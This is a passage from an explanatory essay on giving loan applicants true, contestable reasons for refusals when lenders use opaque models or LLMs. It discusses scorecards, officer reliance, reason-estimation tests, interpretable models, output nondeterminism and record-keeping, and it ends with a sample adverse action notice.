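Explanations don't consistently affect whether people find a decision fair. Belton and colleagues cite one study in which the situation mattered more to people's sense of justice than the style of explanation, and a 160-person experiment in which the type of explanation did affect perceived fairness. They did not test whether explanations help people get credit later, and nobody else seems to have. A lender could find out by randomly assigning refused applicants to different letters and comparing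 how many in each group get a loan within, say, two years.

### Can an explanation show that a refusal was wrong?

Applicants might miss bad decisions even if they understand explanations perfectly. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that common explanation methods don't provide the information needed to overturn a decision. They distinguish recourse from contesting a decision, which means arguing that the lender got it wrong.

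Their argument starts from the lender's own standards. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't observe the future, so it approves anyone whose probability of repayment exceeds a threshold τ:

correct decision: approve if p(x) > τ

actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here x is the applicant's true data and p(x) is the true probability of repayment for people with those data. The lender has only the data in its file, x̃, and its model's estimate, p̂. An explanation describes p̂. To argue that p̂ is wrong, the applicant needs some independent idea of p, and Freiesleben and colleagues assume that she gets it from common sense. They then prove that this helps her little, even if her common sense is right.

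| Explanation | Common-sense rule it may violate | What the conflict proves |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Nearly identical applicants should get the same decision | A wrong decision for someone similar |
| Anchors, which find facts that are enough to fix the model's decision | Certain facts are enough for approval | A wrong decision for someone similar |
| LIME | More debt shouldn't improve an applicant's chances | A wrong probability for someone similar |

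(The proofs also require that "similar" cases are close enough to hers and that LIME's formula fits the model well.)

Suppose a lender refuses a loan to a man whose debt payments are 34% of his income and tells him that 33% would have been low enough. He replies that one percentage point can't matter so much. If he is right, the lender is wrong in one of the two cases, but the error could be the approval at 33% rather than his refusal.

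This is convincing, but it covers only whether the prediction was right. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections. If an explanation reveals that the model counted an applicant's nationality against her, she may have strong grounds for a complaint without showing that she would have repaid.

### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would give the applicant a stronger case.

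The first is disagreement between equally good models. A lender's choice of model depends partly on arbitrary details, such as a random starting point in training. Suppose it trains 100 models by the same process, all good enough to use, and 70 refuse her while 30 approve her. Whichever answer is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. Although the refusal may still be correct, the split would show her that the result depended partly on chance, which is a reasonable basis for asking a person to look again.

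She has a more direct argument if the lender used wrong data. To make it, she needs to see the data and be able to have the model rerun with corrected values. Suppose $390 of her monthly debt payments belongs to another customer. Without it, her payments come to 33% of her income, and the model approves her. The lender then can't easily defend the refusal without questioning its own model. Belton's participants were also best at spotting this kind of error.

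She could also submit evidence the model never considered, such as years of rent paid on time. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the lender makes the best possible use of it. Real models don't meet that condition, and the lender may have no model that includes rent. She would then have to persuade a person that the new evidence outweighs the old, which is harder than correcting a number.

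Rerunning the model with corrected data is a counterfactual test, so the paper's title is stronger than its conclusion. The important difference from an ordinary counterfactual explanation is who chooses the change. A lender searching for the smallest change that leads to approval has no reason to change the figure that happens to be wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, likewise find ordinary counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. They propose letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times.

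Lenders could object that training many models is expensive and that answering queries may expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that these burdens are real, but reply that without such evidence the right to contest a decision may mean little in practice. A lender could start with the cheapest part by showing the applicant the data it used and rerunning the model if she proves that an entry is wrong.

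## How can a lender give true reasons while using an opaque model?

How hard it is to give an applicant true reasons depends on what the lender uses the LLM for. The LLM can extract facts from the applicant's documents for a scorecard that determines the decision, recommend a decision to a loan officer, or make the decision alone. If it decides alone, the lender has to estimate the reasons afterwards.

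| Role of the LLM | Reasons the lender can truthfully give | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts facts for a scorecard | The features that cost her the most points | A fact that the LLM misread or missed |
| Advises a loan officer | What the officer reviewed and held against her | An officer who merely approves the recommendation |
| Decides alone | Features that changed the decision when the lender reran the model | A factor that the estimate missed or misranked |

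### Leaving the decision to a scorecard

Suppose the LLM reads the applicant's payslip, loan statements and credit report and returns four facts, each with a quotation and a page number. Her income is $3,000 a month, her debt payments are $1,380, she has paid late twice in the past year, and her credit history goes back three years. An ordinary program divides 1,380 by 3,000 and looks up the points for her application, which come to 65 out of the 100 she needs. The LLM is still opaque, but the lender can explain the refusal without understanding how the LLM works, because the LLM didn't weigh the facts.

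The LLM can still cause a wrong refusal. If it took both late payments from another customer's page, the applicant's correct score would be 100 and she should have got the loan. From the letter, she would at least know which fact to dispute, and the lender could correct it and score her again. Omissions are harder to catch, because if the LLM misses one of her loans, her score comes out too high and she has no reason to complain.

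Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, tested a similar arrangement on applicants for home equity credit lines. An LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant was using more than 40% of their revolving credit, and answered them for each person. A logistic regression then turned the answers into a decision. Over 15 rounds, the LLM tried to replace questions that hadn't helped. The resulting model was right 69.0% of the time. When the LLM judged the applicants directly, it was right 50.7% of the time and rated 77% to 85% of them as risky, although only half were.

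This result comes from test sets of only about 100 applicants each, and a larger LLM might be a better judge. The data were already in columns, so an ordinary program could have answered the ten questions. Butler and colleagues didn't compare their model with a logistic regression on the original columns, so they haven't shown that it improves on a conventional scorecard. They also warn that extraction errors can corrupt otherwise transparent logic. A lender should therefore measure how often the LLM gets the facts right, separately from how well the scorecard predicts.

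The arrangement works only if the LLM is limited to facts that someone can check. If the scorecard gave points for a "convincing explanation of late payments", the LLM would be judging the applicant again, and the points wouldn't show why it had rated an explanation as unconvincing.

### Letting a loan officer decide

If an officer reads the file and refuses the applicant because her debt, at 46%, exceeds the lender's limit, debt is a true reason for the refusal. This holds even if the LLM recommended refusal because of her short credit history, as long as the officer would have refused her anyway. But if the officer would have approved her without the recommendation, the LLM's unknown reasons helped decide the case, and the letter omits them.

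A lender can't establish whether one applicant's refusal depended on the LLM's recommendation, but it can measure how much its officers depend on the LLM overall. It could take 200 files on which the LLM recommends refusal and hide the recommendation in a random half of them. Suppose officers refuse 40 of the 100 applicants whose recommendation is hidden and 70 of the 100 whose recommendation is shown. Then at least 30 of those 70 refusals, or 43%, depended on the recommendation. A simple precaution is to have officers write down their reasons before they open the recommendation and explain any change of mind afterwards.

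### Estimating the reasons afterwards

If the model decides alone, the lender needs a tool to estimate its reasons. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested free tools and tools from seven companies on conventional lending models. They improved the features that each tool identified as reasons for a refusal and checked whether the predicted risk of default fell by more than when they improved other features. Some tools passed this test, but others did no better than picking features at random. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models. The researchers couldn't say whether even the best tools had found the most important features, because nobody knew which features those were.

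The research was a project of FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests new technology in lending. Its more recent *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which draws on the experience of large American banks, advises lenders not to take the reasons in adverse action notices from a second, simpler model built to imitate the opaque one. Some companies used this method early on, but FinRegLab concludes that it can't accurately measure how much each feature mattered in the original model.

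The framework's example also shows why lenders may need to group features. The four largest Shapley values all concern missed credit card payments, over different periods and types of card, so a letter that listed the top four would in effect give one reason four times. Combining them into one reason, with a total value of 0.7, leaves room in the letter for high credit utilisation (0.2), unsecured balances (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1).

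To test a reason, the lender replaces the features behind it with those of a randomly chosen good applicant and runs the model again. The score should improve, and the reason should drop down the list. The better score is stronger evidence than the drop, because the tool that produced the reason also ranks the list. The lender should also test reasons further down the list. If changing one of those improves the score more, the lender may be giving the applicant the wrong reasons. FinRegLab acknowledges that the test is imperfect, since related features can carry the same risk.

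Turning a correct estimate into prose can introduce new errors. Pratama and Tseng gave a small LLM the four main factors in a refusal. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount, and the loan amount was by far the largest factor. The LLM's explanation omitted it and instead cited his age, income and business plans, all of which had lowered his estimated risk. This single case doesn't show how often such errors happen. Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks: that every factor in the text was on the list, that the text correctly states whether each factor raised or lowered the risk, and that it includes the largest factor. If a text fails, the lender should send a standard template instead. These checks only compare the text with the estimate, so they can't detect a wrong estimate.

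### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that lenders and others should avoid this problem by using models that people can read. If an explanation matched an opaque model completely, lenders could use the explanation to make decisions and would not need the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some applicants, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one in ten. Even an explanation that always agrees with the model may be unfaithful, because it could reproduce a lender's decisions from postcodes when the model used income.

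This argument is strong against explanations that imitate a whole model, but weaker against a single tested claim, such as that the applicant would have got the loan if her debt payments had been 25% of her income. Such a claim can be exactly true without describing anything else about the model.

Rudin's practical objections apply more widely. An officer may know something that isn't in the file, such as that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month, but an opaque model makes it hard to tell how much this should change the result. Complex models also tend to need more inputs, so there are more chances for mistakes. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. If 1% of entries are wrong and the errors are independent, 73% of cases contain at least one error, compared with 4% for the four facts behind the applicant's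 score.

Rudin challenges lenders' usual defense of opaque models, which is that they are accurate. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful features, simple models often do about as well if analysts prepare the data carefully. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and the team gained more from being able to interpret the results and fix the data. She accepts that good interpretable models take more work and expertise.

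She suggests two possible rules. The stricter one would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable ones are. The milder rule seems easy to justify for lending, since a bank that hasn't made the comparison can't know what it gains by using an opaque model.

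### What simpler models cost borrowers

Recent credit data suggest that complex models do have an advantage. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), another FinRegLab study, compared logistic regression with XGBoost on American credit bureau data. XGBoost raised the ROC-AUC from 0.865 to 0.883. With a cautious limit of 3% on predicted risk, it approved 67.7% of applicants, compared with 65.2% for logistic regression, and at least 9% fewer of the people who later defaulted. At limits more typical of high-cost lenders, the gain in approvals shrank or became a loss, but XGBoost screened out even more defaulters.

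Pratama and Tseng found a much larger gap on their public dataset. Their combination of five models had a ROC-AUC of 0.954, against 0.866 for logistic regression. On 6,517 test loans, the combination wrongly flagged 40 good borrowers, while logistic regression wrongly flagged 570 and missed more defaults. More careful preparation of the data might have narrowed the gap, as Rudin would predict, but probably wouldn't have closed it.

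Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* that machine learning particularly helps lenders assess people with little credit history, but also makes disclosure duties less meaningful in practice. Zhao and Cochran can't confirm the benefit because their data included few people with little or no credit history.

Under Zhao and Cochran's cautious limit, XGBoost approves about 250 more of every 10,000 applicants, while about 3,230 still get a refusal with estimated reasons. That could be a reasonable trade-off, but the comparison leaves out models of intermediate complexity. A lender can give each feature its own curve instead of a straight line, limit the depth of a tree model, or require that more debt never improves an applicant's chances. The study doesn't show how much of the gain such models would keep.

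Simple models aren't completely transparent either. FinRegLab points out that developers often pick one of several similar features, such as different measures of a person's highest credit limit, and rarely document why they left out the others.

This gives little reason to let an LLM decide, because the advantage belongs to conventional machine learning, which predicted more accurately than LLMs in published tests on loan tables.

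### Why the same application can get two answers

An LLM may also refuse an application on one run and approve it on the next, because LLMs normally choose each token by a weighted random draw. If "refuse" has a probability of 85%, the model will refuse in about 17 of 20 runs. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely token. Some models, including GPT-5, don't let users change the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

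Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero and found that about 24% of GPT-4o mini's outputs and 9% of Llama 3.1 8B's were distinct. Both are older models, and outputs with different wording can still give the same decision.

*LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of financial tasks, cites research that traced the problem mainly to batch size, the number of requests a provider processes together. Batch size can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, and the order affects rounding. For example, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 can give 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001. The difference rarely matters unless two tokens are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant variation between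 0.2 and 0.8, so borderline applicants are the most exposed to chance.

The lender can measure this by running the same application many times. If the model refuses in 17 of 20 runs, the estimated refusal rate is 85%. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.85, n = 20 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from 64% to 95%. (A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give an impossible upper limit of 101%.) With 170 refusals in 200 runs, the interval narrows to 79%–89%. Even 20 refusals in 20 runs would be consistent with a true rate as low as 84%.

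The same uncertainty affects tests of a reason. If cutting the applicant's debt payments reduces refusals from 17 in 20 to 8 in 20, debt very probably matters, but a fall from 17 to 14 could easily be chance.

Three approvals in 20 runs also mean that the applicant might have got the loan on the same facts. A lender that lets an LLM decide should decide in advance how many runs to do and how to combine the results, so that nobody can rerun a case until they get the answer they want. It could refer close splits to an officer. A scorecard always gives the same points for the same facts, so a lender that uses one only has to check whether the extracted facts vary. It could extract them twice and have someone review any that differ.

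### What to record

If the applicant complains a year later, the lender will need to reconstruct what happened. An invented record for the scorecard arrangement might contain the following:

| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, settings, date and time | Identifies the model that read the file |
| Prompt | The full instructions sent | Shows what the lender asked for |
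| Documents retrieved | Payslip, loan statements and credit report, with the pages supplied | Shows what the model could have read |
| Output | The unedited reply, with its quotations | Reveals extraction errors |
| Human changes | Officer corrected late payments from three to two | Separates the model's mistakes from the officer's |
| Decision | Scorecard version, 65 points, 100 needed | Lets anyone recalculate the result |
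| Stated reasons | Debt payments and late payments | Allows comparison with the points lost |

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) gives researchers similar advice, including keeping the raw outputs. It warns that providers sometimes change a model without announcing it. A rerun next year might test a different model under the same name. If an LLM makes the decision, the lender should also save the result of every test run, including any approvals. If an officer decides, the record also needs the LLM's recommendation, the officer's own reasons and the time of each.

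With a scorecard, the lender depends much less on continued access to the LLM, because anyone with the documents and the list of points can check the four facts and add up the score by hand.

### A notice the lender can support

Based on the scorecard, the lender could write to the applicant:

> We have refused your application for a personal loan. The main reasons are:
>
> 1. Your debt payments are too high for your income. We counted payments of $1,380 a month, which is 46% of your monthly income of $3,000.
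> 2. Your credit report shows two late payments in the past year.
>
> We would have approved this application if your debt payments had been 25% of your income, or if you had made no late payments. Our criteria may change before you apply again.
>
> If any of these facts is wrong, you can send us evidence, and we will correct the error and score this application again.

(A real notice would also need the standard legal statements and details of the credit report.)

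The lender ranked the reasons by how far the applicant's points fell below the maximum for each feature. According to FinRegLab, some lenders prefer this method because the ranking stays the same when they change the pass mark. The letter also lists debt and income separately. FinRegLab suggests that "debt-to-income ratio" alone may be less useful, because the applicant can't tell which of the two caused the problem, and the figures may come from different sources.

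| Claim in the notice | Support if the scorecard decides | Support if the LLM decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Debt and late payments were the main reasons | She lost 40 and 35 points for them, and 15 for her short history | An estimate that may depend on the method |
| Payments are $1,380 and income is $3,000 | An officer checks the loan statements and payslip | The same check, which doesn't show that the figures mattered |
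| She paid late twice | An officer finds both entries in the credit report | The same check, with the same limit |
| Debt payments at 25% would have been enough | The score rises to 105 | Repeated reruns; 8 refusals in 20 would make "would have approved" too strong |
| No late payments would have been enough | The score rises to 100 | Repeated reruns |
| The lender will score the application again | The same scorecard is on file | The provider may have changed or retired the model |

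If the lender had instead used the LLM whose refusal depended on her short credit history, and had trusted its explanation about debt and late payments, the lender could have sent her the same letter. Every figure about her would still be correct, but the reasons would be false, and she could spend a year paying off debt that hadn't caused the refusal.

The lender could still have written a true letter by first testing every combination of her figures and the reference applicant's, but that is practical only when there are few features.
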